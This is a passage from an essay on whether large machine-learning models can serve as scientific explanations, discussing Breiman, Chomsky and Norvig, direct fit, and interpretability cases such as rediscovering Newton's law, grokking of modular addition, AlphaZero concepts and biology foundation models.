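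Sullivan could reply that a missing mechanism is one kind of missing link, since she also asks for evidence that the causes in a model match those in the world. But Jensen's term is a better guide to what researchers should do next, and it fits AlphaFold better. The contests described earlier provide excellent evidence that AlphaFold predicts the right shapes, so there is little uncertainty about the link between its output and real proteins, but how the chain reaches its shape remains uncertain.

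More data of the same kind may not help identify a mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when researchers learn only from observations, many incompatible mechanisms can produce almost the same relationships in the data. Then neither accurate predictions nor a coherent story is good evidence that a proposed mechanism is right. AlphaFold's training structures show proteins that have already folded, and a chain could reach the same final shape by many different routes. To find out which route it takes, biologists have to observe proteins while they are folding.

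## The case for accepting large models as explanations in their own right

In some subjects, the correct account may be too long for anyone to state. A large fitted model might then be the best account people can have, even if a biologist studying protein folding hopes for a mechanism she can describe to someone else. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, hints at this in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). He calls mathematics the language of physics and says biology's is "something far messier", which AI is well suited to translate. Statisticians were debating the same issue twenty years before AlphaFold 2.

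### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman pictured nature as a black box. Inputs x, such as a patient's blood tests, go in, and an output y, such as whether the patient survives, comes out. What he called the data modeling culture, which he thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes a simple form for what happens inside the box. A common choice is

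y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + noise,

which leaves only the b's to fit. The algorithmic modeling culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts y well in new cases.

Breiman complained that data modelers mistook conclusions about their models for conclusions about nature. Suppose a study fits university salaries with a weighted sum of 25 measures of academic performance plus gender, and the weight on gender isn't zero. This is evidence of discrimination only if salaries roughly follow such a sum, and the usual tests are bad at detecting when they don't. In a simulation with seven variables, Breiman found that standard tests accepted a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Even with a simple equation, it can also be unclear which variables matter. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and often many of the resulting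 equations fit within 1% of the best one.

His main example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that every patient would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. The error rate was 17.4% for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, and 12.3% for a random forest. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which classifies a patient through a series of yes-or-no questions. The program grows each tree from a different random sample of patients and considers only a few randomly chosen variables for each question. The forest then predicts the outcome that most of its trees predict.

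Nobody can follow how a hundred trees together reach a prediction, and Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability. But he could still learn from the forest by shuffling one variable's values among the patients and measuring how many more mistakes the forest then made. Variables 12 and 17 mattered most. Logistic regression had ranked variables 7 and 11 highest, but when Breiman ran it on those two alone, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting that every patient survives. He concluded that statisticians should aim for accurate information rather than interpretability, and that the more accurate model usually provides that information.

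The example also gives some support to the other culture. Variables 12 and 17 carry nearly the same information, and logistic regression on variable 12 alone was wrong 15.7% of the time, a lower error rate than logistic regression on all 19 variables. Once the forest had identified variable 12 as important, a formula using only that variable recovered about a third of the forest's advantage over the full regression.

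David Cox, who invented one of the survival models Breiman criticised, replied that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data, such as how many cancers a country would avoid if doctors used X-rays 10% less. Breiman agreed that such questions require some knowledge of the underlying process. A later comment on Breiman's essay, also titled *Statistical Modeling*, suggests adding a third culture of causal modeling. Perhaps 2% of statisticians belonged to it in 2016.

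Another critic, Brad Efron, wrote that the whole point of science is to open up black boxes. Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accepted general relativity even though its equations are much harder than Newton's. This comparison doesn't help him much, because general relativity, though hard to solve, has almost no free parameters and so is the kind of theory his opponents want.

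### Chomsky and Norvig on language

Language is a good test of Breiman's view because linguists have proposed compact theories of it. Noam Chomsky, the most influential of them, said at a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that statistical models had brought a new notion of success into science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

Chomsky often compares linguistics with physics, as he did in a 2010 lecture quoted in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. In a 2012 interview with The Atlantic, he imagined replacing the physics department with endless videotapes of what happens outside the window and a computer to analyse them. The computer might predict the next scene better than any physicist. But physicists learned the laws of motion by studying artificial cases, such as a ball on a frictionless plane, and the tapes contain no such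 cases.

For Chomsky, linguistics is about the knowledge that allows people to speak, and what they say is only evidence of it. In the 1980s he hoped to describe this knowledge with a few universal principles and a set of switches. A Spanish speaker can say "Tengo hambre" ("have hunger") without a word for "I", while an English speaker says "I'm hungry". One switch, the pro-drop parameter, was supposed to explain this difference and others that seemed to go with it, such as whether the subject can follow the verb. If this had worked, it would have been the kind of unification Kitcher admired.

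The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that English speakers drop pronouns too (as in "Can't complain"), so a single switch doesn't fit the facts. He also thinks grammar comes in degrees. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but somebody once wrote "It quaked her bowels". A grammar that sorts sentences into good and bad must either reject this one or let in many others that sound wrong, while a probabilistic model can treat it as rare.

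In 1957 Chomsky argued against statistical models with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." It is grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not, though English speakers had presumably never encountered either. Norvig trained a crude statistical model on books from 1800 to 1954, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times higher.

Norvig accepts that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of parameters. He thinks people can still learn from where it succeeds, where it fails, and how quickly it improves with more data. In his view, languages are products of biological and cultural accidents, so a theory that puts simplicity first will get them wrong.

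Norvig gives the example of judges who all shake hands with one another. Among n judges, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. For a court of up to nine judges, a table with the entries 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36 gives the same answers, and Norvig regards the table and the formula as the same theory. But he admits that the formula is more useful if the court gains a tenth judge, because it gives 45 and the table has no entry for ten. Chomsky expects to find something like the formula behind language, and Norvig expects much of language to be more like the table.

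Today's language models write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages, so Chomsky was wrong if he meant that statistics can't capture grammar. His better question is why human languages have the grammars they do. He has argued that language models can't help answer it because they would learn impossible languages just as easily as human ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on scrambled versions of English that people could not plausibly speak. The models learned these less well than ordinary English. This is some evidence that the models share a few human learning biases, though it doesn't explain where the biases come from in either case.

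### Direct fit

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) extends Breiman's argument to the brain. The human brain has over 100 trillion adjustable connections and learns from an enormous amount of experience. Hasson and colleagues think that brains and artificial networks fit themselves directly to the world without finding the rules that generated what they observe, whereas neuroscientists usually look for a few simple rules behind what the brain does.

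Large fitted models rely on interpolation, which means estimating a new case from known cases on either side of it. Someone who knows the temperature at one o'clock and two o'clock can make a good guess for half past one without knowing any meteorology. Extrapolation, such as guessing the temperature next month, is much harder without a theory.

Hasson and colleagues fitted a network with about 180,600 weights to 10,000 points from a sine wave, a regular up-and-down curve, with x between −5 and 5. A formula with one free parameter would have been enough. For new points in that range, the network was as accurate as the formula. They also tested the network outside it, as far out as −15 and 15, and there it failed completely.

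Next they kept the wave in the middle but replaced everything outside it with a randomly wandering line, so no short formula described the whole curve. They fitted the same network to 30,000 points from the full range, and it predicted new points well. In this artificial example, the sine formula would have given wrong predictions almost everywhere outside the middle. A learner with broader experience has to extrapolate less often.

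In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram did a similar experiment and also varied the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit in the network applies. Each choice produced different predictions beyond the range of the training data. Predictions there depend on the network's design, and the data can't correct them.

Dense sampling is more demanding than the one-dimensional example suggests. Ten samples can cover a line, but covering a ten-dimensional space equally finely takes ten billion. A colour photograph of 220 by 220 pixels has 145,200 dimensions, so no collection of photographs could come close to filling the space. Hasson and colleagues discuss FaceNet, a face-recognition network that reduces each photograph to 128 numbers. It works because real faces vary in far fewer ways than photographs can. The researchers accept that direct fit needs a world with stable structure,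 but they also call the process "mindless". That seems too strong, because finding 128 useful dimensions among 145,200 is a discovery about faces, even if it isn't a law.

Hasson and colleagues compare direct fit to evolution. Natural selection is a simple theory of how complicated organisms arise, and biologists accept it even though they can't predict the animals of a million years from now. The comparison is a fair reply to the view that every explanation must extrapolate. But evolutionary theory also explains particular facts, such as why whales have small hip bones (their ancestors had legs). Direct fit would be more convincing as a theory of the brain if it could explain particular facts about the brain in the same way.

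Hasson and colleagues concede that people can do more than interpolate. People look for global rules and apply them to situations unlike any they have met, as Maxwell did when he predicted radio waves. They leave open how this ability arises from direct fit.

### Explaining the recipe instead of the network

Even if a trained network has no short description, the procedure that produced it might have one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights that nobody knows how to summarise.

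Supporters of large models think the models' size reflects the subject matter. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for the board game Go, although people have written instruction books about it for centuries. Everyday knowledge is even harder to reduce to rules. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns hold them, but these facts don't follow from any principle.

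Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose to explain a network by its architecture (how the units are connected), its objective (the score that training improves) and its learning rule (how the weights change). They recommend the same approach to neuroscientists. The limited capacity of the human genome, at most 6 billion bits, supports their argument. Specifying the brain's wiring would take more than 100 trillion bits, even at one bit per connection, so genes can't specify most of it, though they can specify rules for how the brain grows and learns.

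FaceNet shows how such an explanation works. Its architecture is a stack of 22 layers. Its objective uses three photographs at a time: a and p show the same person, and n shows someone else. If f(a) stands for the 128 numbers that the network assigns to photograph a, training aims for

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖².

Two pictures of the same person should end up closer together than pictures of two different people, by at least a margin m. The learning rule is gradient descent.

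This recipe, together with the choice of photographs, explains why people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they rarely see. Hasson and colleagues say FaceNet would have the same weakness if trained only on Western faces, because it would never have had to tell other faces apart. The explanation also implies that the effect depends on experience rather than ancestry. Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues confirmed this in 2005 with Korean adults whom European families had adopted as children. Like the French participants, the adoptees recognised white faces better than Asian ones.

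But the recipe doesn't explain why the network confuses one particular woman with another. That depends on which features the weights respond to, and the recipe doesn't specify them. It also leaves out the photographs. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled pictures. If so, the explanation isn't very compact.

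The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins defend explanations of this kind against a stricter standard. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Carl Craver and David Kaplan required the parts of an explanatory model to correspond to parts of the real mechanism. Cao and Yamins allow the correspondence to be more abstract. Their main example is a network that Yamins and others trained to recognise objects. Its successive layers match successive areas of the primate visual system. Although the network itself was not trained to imitate neurons, weighted sums of units in its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons in the last of these areas.

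Cao and Yamins explain the match by the difficulty of the task. A hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, perhaps so few that brains and networks end up with similar ones. The objective would then explain the mechanism, just as the need to move through water explains why sharks and dolphins have similar shapes. The match isn't close enough to establish this. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People usually identified it as a cat, but the networks usually classified it as an elephant. The networks had learned to recognise objects without relying on shape as people do.

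This kind of explanation also suits only some subjects. How brains learn is part of why they work as they do, but proteins don't learn to fold, so the recipe behind AlphaFold can't explain folding in the same way.

### Rules without shortcuts

Sometimes scientists know the rules exactly and still can't say briefly what will happen. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram illustrates this with programs called cellular automata. In one of them, rule 30, every cell in a row is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 in the next row if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, the first five rows are:

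```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues in a way that looks random. For a falling ball, we can use the formula gt²/2 to find the position after one second without working out the earlier positions. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding the outcome takes about as much work as running the process. He believes irreducible processes are common in nature. He bases this mostly on experiments with simple programs and on a general principle he proposes, rather than on proofs for particular natural systems.

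Wolfram thinks science succeeds by finding "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of a system that people can predict with less work. To see whether a network could find them, he trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network had to continue a pattern from its first half. It was right where the pattern was simple but often only vaguely right where it was complicated, and more training didn't seem likely to help much. A system that worked out the rule and ran it would get everything right, but it wouldn't save any work.

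Irreducibility supports only part of the case for large models. Rule 30 has a compact theory that fits in one sentence, so it isn't an example of a subject that lacks such a theory. The difficulty, as with quantum mechanics and protein folding, is working out the consequences. A network can help here if it finds a shortcut that nobody has put into a formula. DeepMind's GNoME learned to approximate the results of quantum calculations that take too long to run for millions of materials, and Kohli reports that it proposed 380,000 new materials likely to be stable. AlphaFold's success also suggests that the final shape of a protein is more reducible than many people feared. But if a process really is irreducible, a large model can't avoid the full computation either.

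### Doing algebra with models

Nielsen's third answer about AlphaFold was that large models may become explanations once people learn what to do with them. His comparison with hundred-page equations has some good precedents. In 1985 the physicists Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor calculated how two gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, can collide and produce four. The calculation involved 220 diagrams, and the result filled several pages. Within a year, that long result had led them to guess a one-line formula for an important class of such collisions, and it worked for any number of gluons.

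Researchers already have a few comparable operations for networks. One is distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the outputs of a large one. In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton distilled a network for recognizing handwritten digits into a decision tree. The network was right 99.2% of the time, the distilled tree 96.8%, and a tree trained directly on the digits 94.5%. The distilled tree was easier to follow than the network, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a person could read even this tree.

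Merging models can look surprisingly like arithmetic. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained a language model on toxic comments and recorded how much each weight changed:

change = weights after training − weights before training.

They then subtracted this change from the original weights, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely reduced the model's general ability. They did not need to know what any single weight meant, much as a physicist can add two long expressions without reading every term.

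Each step in simplifying an equation preserves its truth, so the short result is as reliable as the long expression. Operations such as distilling a network do not currently offer this guarantee. The distilled model is known to behave similarly to the original only on the cases someone has checked.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel raised another problem by imagining that astronomers in 1500 had trained a network on the positions of the planets. Ptolemy's ancient system put the Earth at the centre and corrected the planets' paths with small circles called epicycles. By examining the network, the astronomers might have found one more epicycle, and then another. Copernicus's system put the Sun at the centre, but at first it was no more accurate and used even more epicycles. Patel doubted that anyone would reach it by simplifying Ptolemy's system a little at a time.

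Nielsen agreed that we "don't have the verbs yet" for working with models. He suggested demanding ever simpler versions, such as one that keeps 90% of the accuracy with 10% of the complexity, and treating the first huge model as scaffolding. He also explained that Einstein had to replace Newton's theory of gravity because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light.

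Einstein began with a contradiction between two theories, as the modern derivation of Maxwell's extra term does. When two networks disagree, however, people usually average their outputs, which often improves the prediction but discards the disagreement. Scientists still lack a way to tell which disagreements are noise and which mean that an assumption is wrong, and they would need one for large models to play the role Nielsen imagines.

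### Centaur: a large model of human choices

In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tested these ideas with Centaur, a model they published in *Nature*. Psychology has hundreds of small theories, each made for one kind of task, while Centaur is a single model for all of those tasks. The team started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the experiment's instructions and what the participant has done so far.

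The team tested Centaur on people whose data hadn't been used to train it. Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models from psychology and about 56% for Llama without the extra training. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in which the team compared them. It also predicted choices well when the team changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and in a test of logical reasoning, a subject its training didn't cover.

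Several psychologists deny that this makes Centaur a theory of cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. Most people can repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond, which is too fast for any nervous system. A theory of memory should explain why people forget the eighth or ninth digit, but the process that produces Centaur's answers doesn't have that limit.

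Other critics question what Centaur's accuracy means. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an order to keep giving the same answer, which a person would have obeyed. In some of the tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. One likely reason is that people's earlier choices reveal a lot about their later ones, whatever the task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions without a real person's choices to guide it, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

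These results are a serious problem for the claim that Centaur works as the mind does, but they matter less for Binz and colleagues' use of it to improve a simpler model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but this rule did not. In many of them, people had sided with the most reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that weighs both considerations predicted the choices about as well as Centaur.

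*Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) likewise recommends using large models of the brain to inform interpretable ones, not to replace them. In the ratings experiment, researchers used Centaur to find how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where the first rule failed. The revised one-line formula is the explanation that psychologists can use, criticise and try on other decisions.

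## The case for digging explanations out of large models

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to repair a one-line formula, which fits Nielsen's second answer about AlphaFold, that people may be able to extract explanations from a large model even if the model itself isn't an explanation. This view is compatible with everything Friedman and Kitcher said about what makes a theory explanatory, and adds that a fitted model is a good place to look for such theories. Measurements of nature are noisy and incomplete, whereas researchers can run a fitted network as often as they like, including on cases nobody has measured, and can inspect every number inside it.

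### Why networks are hard to read

In Newton's formula for gravity, each symbol stands for something: the two masses, the distance between them, or the strength of gravity. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such models "elementwise representational" and argue that neural networks generally aren't. They imagine a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' grades in Portuguese and mathematics are related. Both grades run from 0 to 20. She fits a straight line to real school data:

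maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The first number is the predicted maths grade of a pupil with an average Portuguese grade. The second means that each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three-quarters of a point more in maths.

Laura then trains a three-layer network on all the recorded data about the pupils, such as their age and their parents' education. The average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, partly because the network uses more information than the line. But a large weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on the other weights. Single units are no easier to interpret. One unit in an image-recognition network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Some training methods encourage networks to spread information across many units. Dropout, for example, switches off random units at each step,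 so the network can't depend on any one of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore call the analysis of single elements a "hopeless enterprise". They recommend starting with a question about the world and using the whole network to answer it. Laura wants to know how maths grades depend on Portuguese grades, so she averages the network's predictions over all pupils with a given Portuguese grade. The averages rise strongly only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range there are too few pupils to say much. She couldn't have found this pattern with the straight line, though it is still an association and doesn't establish causation.

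Extracting explanations from large models doesn't seem hopeless, because researchers have managed to interpret the parts of a network when they designed those parts to mean something, and when the task was small enough for them to study every weight.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits given data. A typical program starts with simple formulas, changes and combines them at random, and keeps the ones that fit well for their length. The search is slow because there are so many possible formulas (ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten) and because gradient descent can't turn one formula into another by small steps.

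In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues reduced the work by fitting a network first and then searching for a formula that matched one part of it. They used NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), recorded every half hour from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first thirty years and kept the last three for testing.

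For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small network takes the position of one body relative to the other, along with an adjustable number for each body. Its output is an arrow. The program adds up all the arrows that act on a body and divides by that body's number:

acceleration of body i = (sum of the arrows on i) / mᵢ.

Gradient descent adjusted the weights and the numbers mᵢ together until the accelerations matched the observed ones. The arrows then acted as forces and the numbers as masses, although the team had supplied only the Sun's mass, which they set to 1 as the unit. The fitted masses were off by 9.1% on average.

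Next, the team took 500 examples of the network's arrows and searched for a formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The search tried more than 100 million candidates and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra length. The winner was

**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Dividing an arrow of length r by r³ leaves a force that weakens as 1/r², so this is Newton's law of gravitation.

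Finally, Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits had drifted from the real ones after several months, but the formula with the new masses predicted the three test years about as well as Newton's law with the true masses. The formula was therefore more accurate than the network it came from. It should also work for whole galaxies, where the network would fail because it was trained on nothing like them.

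The remaining errors also have a physical explanation. A heavier body feels a proportionally stronger pull, so its own mass cancels out of its acceleration. Its mass shows only in its effect on other bodies, so the method did worst on bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

This is an impressive result, but the team built a lot of physics into the network beforehand:

- Forces act between pairs of bodies, and the forces on a body add up.
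- Acceleration is force divided by mass (Newton's second law).
- Two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other (his third law).
- The law is the same everywhere and in every direction. The network received only relative positions, and the team rotated the whole solar system at random during training.
- The network handled distances and forces on a logarithmic scale, on which an inverse-square law is a straight line.

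The computer still had to find how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needed this help, and in 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues could not recover the force law from transformers trained on orbits without such help.

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the method also produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter at a given place, based on the masses of nearby cosmic structures. The data came from a detailed simulation, so the formula summarises consequences of physics that programmers had already written into it. The formula is still useful, as the one-line formula for colliding gluons was, but astronomers would need to test it against real observations before treating it as a discovery about dark matter.

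### A network that adds by turning circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It had no designed parts for them to work with. They had trained it to add modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

There are 12,769 possible sums, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. At first, it memorised these and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it began to get nearly all the others right. In his 2023 talk, Nielsen says Nanda and his collaborator Tom Lieberum spent weeks looking inside the network to find out what had changed.

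They found that the network represents each number as an angle and adds by rotating. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that counting up by one turns the angle by k/113 of a full circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of wa and wb and combines them according to two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

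It then scores every possible answer c with a third:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

Take 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17, and let k = 14. The number 70 corresponds to 14 × 70/113 = 8.673 turns. Whole turns make no difference, so its angle is 0.673 of a turn, or 242.1°. The angle for 60 is 156.1°. The first identity gives

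(−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786,

which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle for 17.

One value of k isn't enough. With k = 14, the angle for 25 is only 3.2° away from the angle for 17, so the two answers get almost the same score. The network used five values, and their scores add up to a clear winner:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
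| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The table counts the five values equally, while the network gives them somewhat different weights.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing waves from the network. When they removed the waves for these five values of k, the network's answers were no better than chance. When they instead removed all the other waves, it did slightly better than before. A one-line formula, the sum of five cosines, accounted for 95% of the variation in the outputs of a network with more than 200,000 weights.

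Nobody learned anything new about addition, but the model's method surprised the researchers, who had done nothing to encourage it. Someone who had looked for the way schoolchildren add, by carrying digits, would have found nothing.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to a visibly different method for the same sums. The paper argues that one abstract algorithm lies behind the different methods. If they had no shared algorithm, a researcher who extracted a method from one accurate network might learn more about that network's training than about the subject. People can check a method for addition against known mathematics, but they usually have no such check for proteins.

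### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. People can learn from it just by watching it play. Nielsen describes a study of the top ten players in 2019, the year after many of its games became public. Most of them changed little, but Magnus Carlsen's early advances of the pawn on the board's right edge became more than four times as frequent when he played White. He also gained 37 rating points, while six of the ten lost points. Such a study can't show that AlphaZero caused any of this. As Nielsen says, watching also reveals only which moves the program tends to play, not why they are good.

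Researchers have also looked inside networks with probes, which test whether a quantity can be read off from a network's internal activity. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the units' activities, which researchers fit to examples where they already know the quantity. With this method, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that AlphaZero's network represents many concepts that human players use. But researchers have to choose a concept before fitting a probe for it, so such probes aren't suited to finding new concepts.

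Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched without naming any concept in advance. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The team compared the chosen continuation with rejected ones and looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Roughly, v measures something that the good plan has more of. Among all the lists that met the condition, they picked the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few units.

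Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the team filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then played better in new positions of the same type. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

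Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

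In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop where a pawn can chase it away before moving it to the square the grandmaster chose immediately. This seemingly wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

The study gives good reason to think that people can learn from a network's internal activity, but it was very small. The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from the players expecting strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

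It is also hard to say what the grandmasters learned, because the method doesn't describe concepts in words. The team tried to explain the bishop puzzle as a plan that exploits the opponent's weaknesses to improve White's pieces and restrict Black's, but that description fits a great deal of good chess. By de Regt and Dieks's test, the players had made progress, because they could recognise what to do in new positions without long calculation. A supporter of compact theories would say that they had gained a skill but still lacked an explanation they could write down.

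### Findings from models of biology

Chess has an agreed standard of success, but in biology researchers have to find out whether a pattern inside a model reflects the organism, the laboratory or the model's training.

Their main tool for unlabelled searches is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few items from a long list of "features". It is trained to reproduce the activity accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers hope that a unit that responds to cats, cars and bees will separate into a cat feature, a car feature and a bee feature. They then look at which inputs activate each feature and try to name it.

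Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, extracted more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Many features matched known biology, grouping genes that work together and proteins that interact. But the features contained very little about which genes control which others. Even after Kendiukhov added data from several tissues, they reflected regulation by only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. The models had mostly learned which genes go together, but a biologist also needs to know which genes control others to explain why a gene is active.

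Features can also be less general than they first appear. In Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, the developers found a feature that responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. It picked out the viral DNA cleanly in some and responded almost at random in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, while a classifier that used Evo 2 scored 0.680.

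The most ambitious recent claim concerns Alzheimer's disease. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, partly on such fragments. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's from blood samples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how the two companies found out what the classifier was responding to. Earlier studies had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, so the companies expected methylation to matter most. Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the model. But nine features from a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the disease predictions, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

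The researchers then built a much simpler model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 most reliable of the resulting 2,478 numbers. They fitted the model to data from 81 people and tested it on 25 others from a separate study. Given a randomly chosen patient and a randomly chosen healthy person, it rated the patient as more likely to be the one with the disease 78% of the time. Similar models based on methylation alone scored 55%, barely better than guessing.

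On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). That claim is premature, because the test included only 25 people and the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 95%. Goodfire also says that length might reflect the disease or only some difference in how the groups of samples came about, and that experiments will be needed to find out which. For now, the study has produced a simple and surprising hypothesis, which the accuracy of Pleiades alone could not have provided.

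Chemists have gone further, though they examined their networks in less detail. In 2023 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues trained networks on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds and used them to score 12 million more as possible antibiotics. For promising compounds, they searched for the smallest piece of the molecule that still received a high score by itself. These pieces pointed to a new structural class of antibiotics. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and one from the new class reduced drug-resistant staphylococcus infections in mice. The researchers had extracted a new chemical pattern associated with killing bacteria and confirmed it by experiment, but they needed separate experiments to study how the compounds kill bacteria.

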